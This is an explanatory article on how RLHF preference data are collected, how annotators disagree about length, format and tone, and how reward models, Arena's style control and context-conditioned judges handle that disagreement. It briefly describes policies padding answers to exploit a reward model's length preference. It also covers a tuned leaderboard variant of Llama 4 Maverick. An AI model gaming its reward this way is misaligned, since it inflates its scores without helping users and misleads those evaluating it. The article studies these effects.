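# Aligning language models to varied, context-dependent and ambiguous preferences about style and presentation

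## How preference data are collected and how often people disagree

Language models learn how to answer questions partly from human choices. A developer shows a person two answers to the same question, records which one the person prefers, and trains the model on many thousands of these choices. Some choices depend on accuracy, but many depend on presentation, such as how long the answer is, whether it uses bullet points, how formal it sounds and how much knowledge it assumes. People often disagree about presentation, and one person may choose differently in another situation or on another day. Standard training nevertheless fits a single scoring rule to all the choices.

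### From a choice to a trained model

Researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, traditionally calculated by a formula that an engineer writes by hand. That works for a board game, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores the clarity of an explanation or the tact of an email. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the alternative, inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours, to two papers that proposed it independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about ten years later.

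*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, then collects preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt (a question or request), two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator chose. Annotators are people paid to compare or rate responses. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT and 31,000 in the final step, and InstructGPT's recipe became the standard one around the time of ChatGPT's release.

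Kaufmann and colleagues give three practical reasons to train a separate reward model. Ordinary supervised learning is enough to fit it, developers can test it on its own, and they can then train the policy on prompts that no annotator has seen. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training than InstructGPT did. RLHF is one of several stages, and the one that most affects presentation. Lambert describes preference learning as largely about the style of language, and leaves skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics, mostly to other methods.

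A choice is not a number, so the reward model needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the chance that a person chooses response A over response B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters; adding ten points to both responses changes nothing. To fit the model, the developer adjusts the rewards so as to minimise the average, over all recorded choices, of the loss

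loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the model gives each response an equal probability of being preferred, close to zero when it gives the annotator's choice a probability near 1, and large when it gives that choice a probability near 0.

The reward in these formulas depends only on the prompt and the response, with no term for who was choosing, what the answer was for, or whether the annotator was tired. Anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model is hidden context. Lambert notes that the respondents who provide RLHF training data show relatively low accuracy, and that this may mask differences in context between users, which a reward model can aggregate without resolving.

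### What training does to a 60/40 split

Suppose that many annotators compare a short answer and a long answer to one question, and that 60% choose the short one. Write Δ for the reward of the short answer minus the reward of the long one. The average loss is

−0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ),

and it is smallest where σ(Δ) = 0.6, that is, at Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. So far nothing has gone wrong. The reward model predicts that 60% of people will choose the short answer, which is true.

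The trouble, if it is trouble, starts with the policy. Left to maximise reward alone, it would always give the short answer, because 0.405 is more than zero. Developers hold it back with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.) The policy maximises average reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a weight that the developer sets. Lambert derives the exact solution: the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). With only two responses in play, the odds of short against long become

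odds after training = odds before × e^(Δ/β) = odds before × 1.5^(1/β).

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the outcome depends on β alone.

| Penalty weight β | Odds, short to long | Share of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

At a weight of 1, the policy reproduces the split. At a weight of 0.1, the exponent is 10 and the odds are 57.7 to 1 in favor of the short answer, so the 40% who chose the long answer would almost never see it. Even a starting model that wrote the long answer 90% of the time would end up giving the short one about 87% of the time.

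Real training is more complicated because a policy has a vast number of possible responses, the reward model is fitted to all the pairs together, and training stops short of the exact optimum. A modest majority in the data can still become near-uniformity in the output, even though the reward model accurately represents the annotators' preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the pairs without a reward model, can have the same effect because it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption and aims at the same optimum.

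Whether 98% is a bad result depends on why the 40% chose as they did. Ignoring them is right if they clicked carelessly, but it is a failure if they learn better from a worked explanation. The loss function can't distinguish these cases because the split is 60/40 in both.

### How annotators work, and what happens to their disagreements

NVIDIA publishes some of the best-documented preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 40,000 response pairs, with contributions from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from two archives of real chatbot conversations, and two different models answered each one. Three to five annotators then judged each pair independently. They used a six-point scale, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better, or marked neither response as valid, and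 explained their choice in a sentence or two. The written guidelines required those judging code, for example, to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established coding styles.

The annotators did not write the prompts, so they had to guess how much detail a stranger wanted and why. They were also following instructions, and Lambert considers it an open question whether professional annotators apply the instructions or their own values. The strength of the preferences they record may also depend on which labour vendor employs them. In these data, annotators from one vendor mostly rated one response as clearly better, while those from another mostly gave ratings at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train annotators differently, though easier prompts could also explain the gap.

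Human judgments are expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a vendor costs about half a million dollars. Many developers replace part of the human work with an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while model data have low noise and high bias. Calling disagreement between people "noise" assumes that it is error rather than a real difference in preference.

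Cleaning the data also hides disagreement. For the HelpSteer3 pairs, Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even those three lay more than two steps apart. Suppose five annotators rate a pair on the scale from −3 to +3, where a positive number favours response 2, and their votes are +2, +2, +1, −2 and −2. The closest three are the positive ones, and their average rounds to +2, so the published data record response 2 as better. The 60/40 split is lost before any reward model is trained. Other developers lose the same information by taking a majority vote. Because the remaining label for such a pair shows no disagreement, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the reward gap up for as long as training continues.

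In *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA collection, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) excluded roughly half of all annotations through such cleaning. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses for helpfulness and four other qualities. The researchers called in two more annotators whenever the first three differed widely, and dropped about 10% of the samples because disagreement persisted. Filtering out disagreement removes differences in individual preference as well as misunderstandings of the task, and the researchers acknowledged that both can make annotators disagree.

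### How often annotators disagree

Measuring disagreement requires the individual votes, which publishers of preference data often withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released them for two datasets. The HelpSteer2 votes cover about 12,000 pairs, including the samples that its makers had dropped. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four judgments each. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which trained reward models on the same data, two of the four judgments came from annotators with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

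Zhang and colleagues count a pair as showing diverging preferences if annotators chose different responses, excluding pairs on which everybody reported a tie or only a slight preference. By that definition, preferences diverge on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These include the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

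These rates depend on how preferences were collected. MultiPref annotators compared the responses directly, while HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference as the preference. The rates also depend on the number of annotators, since one dissenter is enough for a pair to count as a disagreement. The headline rate doesn't show whether a small minority dissents on every pair or people are deeply split on some pairs. Ignoring ties, four annotators would disagree on 39% of pairs if every pair divided the population about 88 to 12, but also if 45% of pairs divided it evenly and the rest not at all.

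Weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, gives a second view. It compares the disagreement between pairs of annotators with the disagreement that would appear if their ratings were matched at random:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between opposite ends of a five-point scale counts sixteen times as much as a one-step difference. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which means that weighted disagreement was 73% and 61% of the level expected by chance.

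The cleaned HelpSteer3 data have a kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying votes, and better annotators probably account for some of the gain. But keeping only the three closest votes out of five will raise kappa on any data, so 0.89 is a much better measure of agreement in the published labels than of agreement among the annotators.

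### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Four of these concern response style, meaning the length, format, tone, technical depth and wording of a response rather than what it asserts.

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. People also disagreed about format. For a question about how Chongqing hot pot differs from Chengdu hot pot, one response compared them aspect by aspect in a numbered list (spiciness, broth, dipping sauces), and the other gave each city its own heading. The example for aesthetic taste is a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's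 nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", for which both models wrote passable verse. Complexity concerns how much expertise the response assumes. Someone who had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" got one explanation that included the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and a simpler one that referred to absurd consequences.

A fifth cause of disagreement is an underspecified prompt. When two models were asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Four more categories concern refusals. Annotators disagree about whether a model should decline for safety reasons, whether it should say that it can't do a task, whether complying is better than refusing, and which of two refusals is better. The last category is errors,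 which some annotators miss and others forgive.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: one refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
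| Errors | 14% | 24% |

The zeros in the HelpSteer2 column are probably due to the prompts. MultiPref includes requests from a collection meant to test harmful behaviour, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. They also report that standard reward models and LLM judges pick a winner about as decisively on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. The frequencies behind the first conclusion come from a small hand-labelled sample: the researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each collection, and three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. The three agreed only moderately on why annotators had disagreed, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. With samples this small, a figure of 38% has a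 margin of error of ten points or more in either direction. Verbosity is clearly a more frequent cause than complexity, but the difference between 38% and 44% is within the margin of error.

Each pair could receive several labels, so the columns add up to about 160%. Summing the four style rows does not give the share of disagreements that style explains; for HelpSteer2 the sum would be 108%. A label also does not establish that style decided anyone's vote, because researchers assigned the causes and looked only at pairs where annotators disagreed. Two responses to one prompt very often differ in length, even when annotators agree. Without a count of those pairs, it is hard to say how much of the 38% or 44% is the background rate of length differences.

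In a follow-up collection, however, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' written reasons for their choices and found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them. The guidelines had told annotators to concentrate on substance, so the low figure may mean that they did, or it may equally mean that they gave substantive reasons because they had been told to judge substance. The figure also excludes verbosity and complexity, which the study counted separately.

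Some of the disagreement may be about how to describe a response rather than whether people like it. HelpSteer2 annotators also scored each response for verbosity, which is more a matter of description than of preference. They agreed less about verbosity than about helpfulness, with kappas of 0.342 and 0.465 in Wang and colleagues' first round, and 0.548 and 0.791 after all the cleaning. Part of that gap may be statistical, because verbosity scores varied less and kappa tends to fall when ratings bunch together. Across the finished data, verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06). This could mean that nobody cared about length, or that many people cared but had opposite preferences, as the hand-labelled pairs suggest.

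### Five readings of a disagreement

A dissenting vote in these collections shows that someone chose the other response on one occasion. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distinguishes label noise, where an annotator makes a mistake, from preference ambiguity, where both responses are valid for different purposes. Research on style makes further distinctions, and its methods rely on five different interpretations of a dissenting vote.

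- Disagreement is noise or bias: people broadly share a standard of quality, and a dissenter made a slip or fell for a surface feature such as length.
- Disagreement comes from missing context: annotators filled in differently who was asking and what the answer was for, and would largely agree if the request had told them.
- Disagreement reflects stable personal taste: some people reliably want brevity and others detail, so the same response should score differently for different users.
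- Disagreement is a split to represent: several responses are acceptable, and, in the argument of *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a system that collapses them into one selected target loses that plurality even if it began with diverse data.
- Disagreement comes from unstable judgments: there may be no settled preference to record, a worry that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises and that gains some support from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where ten people who judged the same pairs again three days later picked the same response 68% of the time.

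## The view that quality is shared and disagreement is noise or style bias

The simplest explanation for disagreement among annotators is that somebody made a mistake, and that the developer's job is to recover the standard they share. Random mistakes differ from person to person and average out over many votes. A bias, such as preferring long answers whatever they contain, pushes many people the same way. Averaging doesn't remove it, so developers try to measure it and subtract it.

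### The case for one standard

People agree when one answer is plainly worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine annotators scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, on questions of fact, mathematics, reasoning, writing and instruction following. Any two annotators' scores correlated at 0.967 on average. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked unpaid website visitors to compare language models that AI agents had trained, and included 102 checks in which one answer was off topic. Voters passed 100 of them. Neither result is much evidence of agreement about two competent answers that differ in length. Tiwari's answers came from a model with only 124 million parameters, and a mix of passable and very poor answers would produce high correlations by itself.

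A single reward also takes less data to build, and outsiders can check it. In July 2026 Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, began to rank models automatically with reward models based on millions of its visitors' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. The company, then called LMArena, had already released the code behind its main rankings as a package, *Arena-Rank*, and it publishes part of its data, so anyone can rerun the calculation. Few outsiders could audit a reward that varied from person to person, which would also need data about each person.

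Another argument for this view is that style misleads evaluators. Kaufmann and colleagues describe spurious correlations, behaviours that earn reward because they usually accompany the real goal, although they have no value themselves. Longer answers often contain more information, for example, so a reward model can end up rewarding length, and a policy can then raise its reward by padding. People may make the same error. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that evaluators shown deliberately flawed answers rated factual errors more leniently than short length or bad grammar. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, reviewed 500 votes from Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if two-way choices were made by coin toss. Surge sells expert labelling, so it gains from doubts about volunteers. If these findings are right, they support correcting people's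 votes, but they also weaken the claim that people largely agree about correctness.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it 70% of the time. A majority of three then picks it 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. This only works if mistakes are independent. If a shared preference for long answers leads 60% of annotators to pick the worse response, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time, and adding annotators makes the wrong label more likely.

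A plain majority also gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a remedy, originally for clinicians whose records of the same patient disagree. Applied to preference pairs, it works like this:

1. Take the majority choice on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
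3. Recalculate the probability that each response is the better one, giving accurate annotators more weight.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

In the simplest version, an annotator with accuracy a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20 and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.41, so one annotator at 90% narrowly outvotes five at 60%. Nobody has to know the right answers in advance, but reliability then means agreement with other people. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two good answers and 40% the longer, and that length decides half of all pairs while everyone agrees on the rest. If so, the annotators who prefer longer answers match the majority half of the time. Their estimated accuracy is 50% and their weight is ln(1), or zero, which is the same weight they would get for guessing,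 even though their preferences are consistent.

Developers can also discard data. HelpSteer2 dropped its most disputed samples, while other filters remove votes because of how people cast them. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and after this and other checks they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes. A reading-time rule ignores which response won, so it is unlikely to filter out a particular taste. Arena's filter could in principle do so. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that their votes are arbitrary. The changelog does not describe the test, so it is unclear how well it separates arbitrary voters from merely unusual ones.

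Clearer instructions can prevent some disagreement. If a guideline tells annotators to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, they will disagree less about length. The resulting labels are useful if the developer wants that rule applied, but they reflect the preference of whoever wrote the guideline. Consistent scoring is also weak evidence that a rule captures what people value. Tiwari had an LLM judge, Llama-3-8B, score every answer three times using a detailed rubric. The judge gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human average.

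### The pull of length

Length is the most studied bias. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined RLHF in three settings and found that much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that scored only length, they still reproduced most of the measured improvement over the model before RLHF. The reward models may have learned little besides length, or longer answers may really have been better at a time when models tended to answer briefly.

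A developer can penalize length directly by training the policy on the reward minus λ times the response's length, with λ set high enough to stop the padding. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) adds a similar penalty to DPO.

Evaluation has the same problem. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, and the model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices with three ingredients: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the reference answer, and how hard the prompt was. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate, which estimates what the judge would have chosen between answers of equal length. The length term has the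 form

tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences),

where tanh is a function that flattens out towards 1. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a gap of two gives 0.96, so the estimated effect of further padding soon levels off.

After the correction, AlpacaEval's correlation with the ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for style, so the comparison was with raw human votes. The increase therefore suggests that the LLM judge valued length more than human voters did. Many people took it as proof that length is a bias, but it doesn't show whether the human voters valued length too much.

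### Style control on Arena

Arena's visitors write a prompt, read two anonymous answers side by side, and vote for one. Each such comparison is a battle, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a rating for every model. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of style to the fit:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

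Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms measure how far the answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight of that feature in voters' choices. Statisticians call such added terms covariates. Each z starts as a relative difference,

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as 0.02 on this measure when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, and as 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. The analyst then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles.

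A single regression estimates the strengths and weights together. It can separate them because each model's style varies from answer to answer. If a model wins more often in battles where its answer is longer, the regression attributes some of its success to length. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which applied the same method to a benchmark with an LLM judge, describes the result as the preference people would have if every answer had the same style.

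Huang and colleagues used the same four features for both rounds of their own voting, and they list Arena's published weights from 2024 for comparison.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Suppose model A wins 60% of its Arena battles against model B, and A's answers exceed B's by one standard deviation on all four style features in every battle. The log-odds of A winning are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which is a lead of 70 points on Arena's rating scale. Under Arena's weights, style accounts for 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323 of the log-odds, or 56 points, and length alone accounts for 43 of those points. The remaining gap in strength is 0.082, or 14 points, which gives A a predicted win rate of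 52% when the two models' answers are equal in style.

In the first adjusted ranking, in 2024, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In the first round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained version by 1,182 to 1,161 before adjustment and by 1,095 to 1,094 after it. The adjustment weights can be unreliable in small samples. Bold text had a clear effect in the first round, which had 795 votes, and none in the second, which had 1,096 votes and was held within days of the first.

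Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, and in 2026 Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. The search leaderboard is an exception. Arena switched its default to the plain Bradley-Terry fit in August 2025 after noticing that style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added two more covariates for a new kind of battle that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. One corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Other leaderboards have adopted similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

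### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of style moving a ranking came in April 2025. Meta launched its Llama 4 models on 5 April and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). That score put it second, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that it dropped to fifth with style control switched on.

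The version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised for human preference. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, Meta said it had tuned the variant for "conversationality". When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd.

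Style control therefore removed only three of the thirty places between the two versions. Ranks exaggerate the gap, since many models have nearly equal scores, but the four covariates clearly missed most of the difference between the versions. Tone may explain some of the rest. When Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emoji and positive or negative sentiment to the fit in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 both lost ground. The tuning may also have improved the substance of the answers in ways that voters noticed. Nobody outside Meta can determine how much each explanation contributed, because the two versions differed in more than presentation.

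Arena changed its rules afterwards. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy in force in April 2026, a company that gives Arena early access to a model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds that the two differ. Companies may still test several anonymous variants before a release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) had criticised undisclosed private testing of this kind, and selective reporting of the scores, for letting companies overfit to the leaderboard. A company that tests many variants can find the style that voters reward even if no one there intends to deceive them.

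### Do adjusted rankings measure quality better?

If the effect of style on votes is a bias, removing it should bring a ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent tested this in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), using data from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They analysed about 137,000 votes on French-language battles between 116 models, and added emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety to the usual features.

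The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Anyone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model would probably see this as a correction.

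Benchmarks that don't use votes gave no such support. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that the researchers could use. However, all seven differences were within the margin of error, and the index lacked GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so the data don't show that adjustment makes rankings worse either. Capability benchmarks are also an imperfect standard for everyday answers, because a model that is excellent at mathematics can still be tiresome to read.

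The effect of formatting is hard to isolate because better models may also format more. In the French data, a model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating. This could be because voters favour formatting itself or because strong models organise their answers well. Li and colleagues raised the same problem in 2024, noting that writing out the steps in answer to a reasoning question makes the answer both longer and better. A regression on observational votes can't separate these explanations. That requires an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed, and Li and colleagues announced plans for randomised trials of this kind.

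### What an average leaves behind

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect of length would leave much of the disagreement unexplained, because some annotators prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer by one standard deviation. If every voter has the same slight preference for length, with a weight of 0.249, each picks the longer answer 56% of the time. If instead 63% of voters have a weight of +1 and 37% have a weight of −1, the first group picks the longer answer 73% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, which also averages to 56%. The regression gives a weight of 0.249 for both populations, so the same small correction changes the ranking by the same amount in each. That correction removes the whole effect of length in the uniform population, but in the divided one the two groups still want different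 answers.

Arena's votes are poorly suited to telling these populations apart. Each battle normally has one voter, so there is no second opinion on the same two answers, and the French release contains no identifiers linking one person's votes. Those data show how averages can conceal opposite effects between tasks. Across all battles, code blocks made almost no difference to the odds of winning (+0.8% per standard deviation), but the figure was +13.1% for programming requests and −6.1% for writing requests. The breakdown is exploratory because simple keyword rules assigned the tasks, but the near-zero average did not mean that voters were indifferent.

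A length penalty during training changes the policy's typical answer and may improve it, but the new typical answer is the same for someone who wanted two sentences and someone who wanted two pages.

### When style is part of quality

Calling a feature a bias assumes that it has no value to the reader. That assumption is safe for Arena's left-hand advantage, because nobody benefits from an answer's position on the screen. It is much less safe for a numbered list in installation instructions, which helps readers keep their place while they type commands. The four covariates count both this list and a condolence letter broken into bullet points as list items, so the adjustment discounts them at the same rate.

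Several results suggest that length is partly quality, up to a point. In the French data, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as would be expected if short answers leave things out and long ones are already complete. In RSI Arena, one agent's model gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens in the first round. After the agent saw people's votes and retrained the model, the median was 508 tokens, and the model's rating gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. These ratings are style-controlled, so they already discount the average appeal of length. The retraining may have improved other things too, but going from a sentence or two to a full answer probably made the answers more helpful, and preferring them for that reason is not a bias.

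Other evidence fits the sceptical view better. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps bold type impresses people at a glance and matters less once they have worked with the answers. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different requests or aims. Whether bold text or a list helps depends on what the reader intends to do with the answer, which neither the regression nor a standard reward model takes as input.

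## The view that the request left out the context

If annotators disagree about style mainly because they imagine different readers, researchers should supply the missing context before averaging the votes or looking for differences in taste.

Annotators can split fairly evenly on a prompt even when those who imagine the same context nearly all agree. Suppose 60% of annotators imagine someone checking a fact on a phone, and 40% imagine a student revising for an exam. The short answer's reward is 3 higher than the long answer's for the phone reader and 3 lower for the student. Then 95% of the first group choose the short answer and 95% of the second choose the long one. Overall, the short answer gets 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 59% of the votes. A reward model trained on these votes without the imagined context learns a weak preference for brevity, although each group has a strong preference.

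Requests often leave out context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five collections that developers use to test models. GPT-4o labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some queries in more than one class. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context. Some of the missing context affects the substance of the answer. For example, whether coffee is good for you depends on whether you have hypertension. Much of the rest affects style, such as the reader's expertise, the intended audience, and the length and format the reader wants.

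### Reward models that receive a context

A conditional reward model receives a stated context, criterion or instruction as well as the prompt and the response. Earlier researchers had suggested choosing a context first and then judging the responses within it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, turned the suggestion into a formal two-step method and tested how well models carry out the second step. Each step can go wrong, and they proved that the total error is never more than the sum of the two. Let c be the true context and ĉ the one that the system picks. Write Δ for the true reward gap between two responses and Δ̂ for the model's estimate of it, with a subscript for the context. Then

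|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model makes even in the correct context. The second is how much its estimate changes because the system picked the wrong context. In the example above, the true gap for the student is −3. If the model estimates −2.5 for a student and +2.5 for a phone reader, and the system wrongly assumes a phone reader, the error is 5.5, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 5 from the wrong context. A wrong guess adds no error when both contexts favour the same answer by the same amount. More specific contexts make judging easier but are harder to guess. At the extreme, a context that names the preferred response makes judging trivial, but guessing that context is as hard as writing the answer.

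The scheme only works if models pay attention to the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a data set of preference reversals, in which changing the context changes the better response:

1. They started from about 42,000 prompts without a single correct answer.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two specific criteria that reasonable people might hold, and two good responses, each of them better under one criterion.
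3. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each result against five requirements and rejected the failures, which left about 32,000 prompts.
4. For each criterion it wrote a scenario that implied the criterion without stating it. After another round of filtering, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion favours essays about nutritional facts and history, and its scenario is a student in a nutrition class. The second favours essays about the effect on the food industry, and its scenario is a student entering a business competition. Every pair of responses appears under both criteria, so a model that doesn't use the criteria scores 50%.

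| Judge | Accuracy with criterion | Accuracy with scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 samples) | 97% | 95% |

The human figures are the best evidence for this view, because they show that context can settle a choice almost completely. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the filters kept only cases where context would settle the choice. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also ruled out broad criteria such as the level of detail, so the data bear only indirectly on length, the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. The trained model's 98.5% overstates how well it would do on other data, because the same generator wrote both the training and the test pairs. On another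 collection with stated contexts, training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

Models can also ignore the context they are given. When Pitis and colleagues asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor responses highly, the original Mistral model still chose the usual winner in 65% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The trained version did so in 52%, but a judge that followed the instruction would rarely have chosen it.

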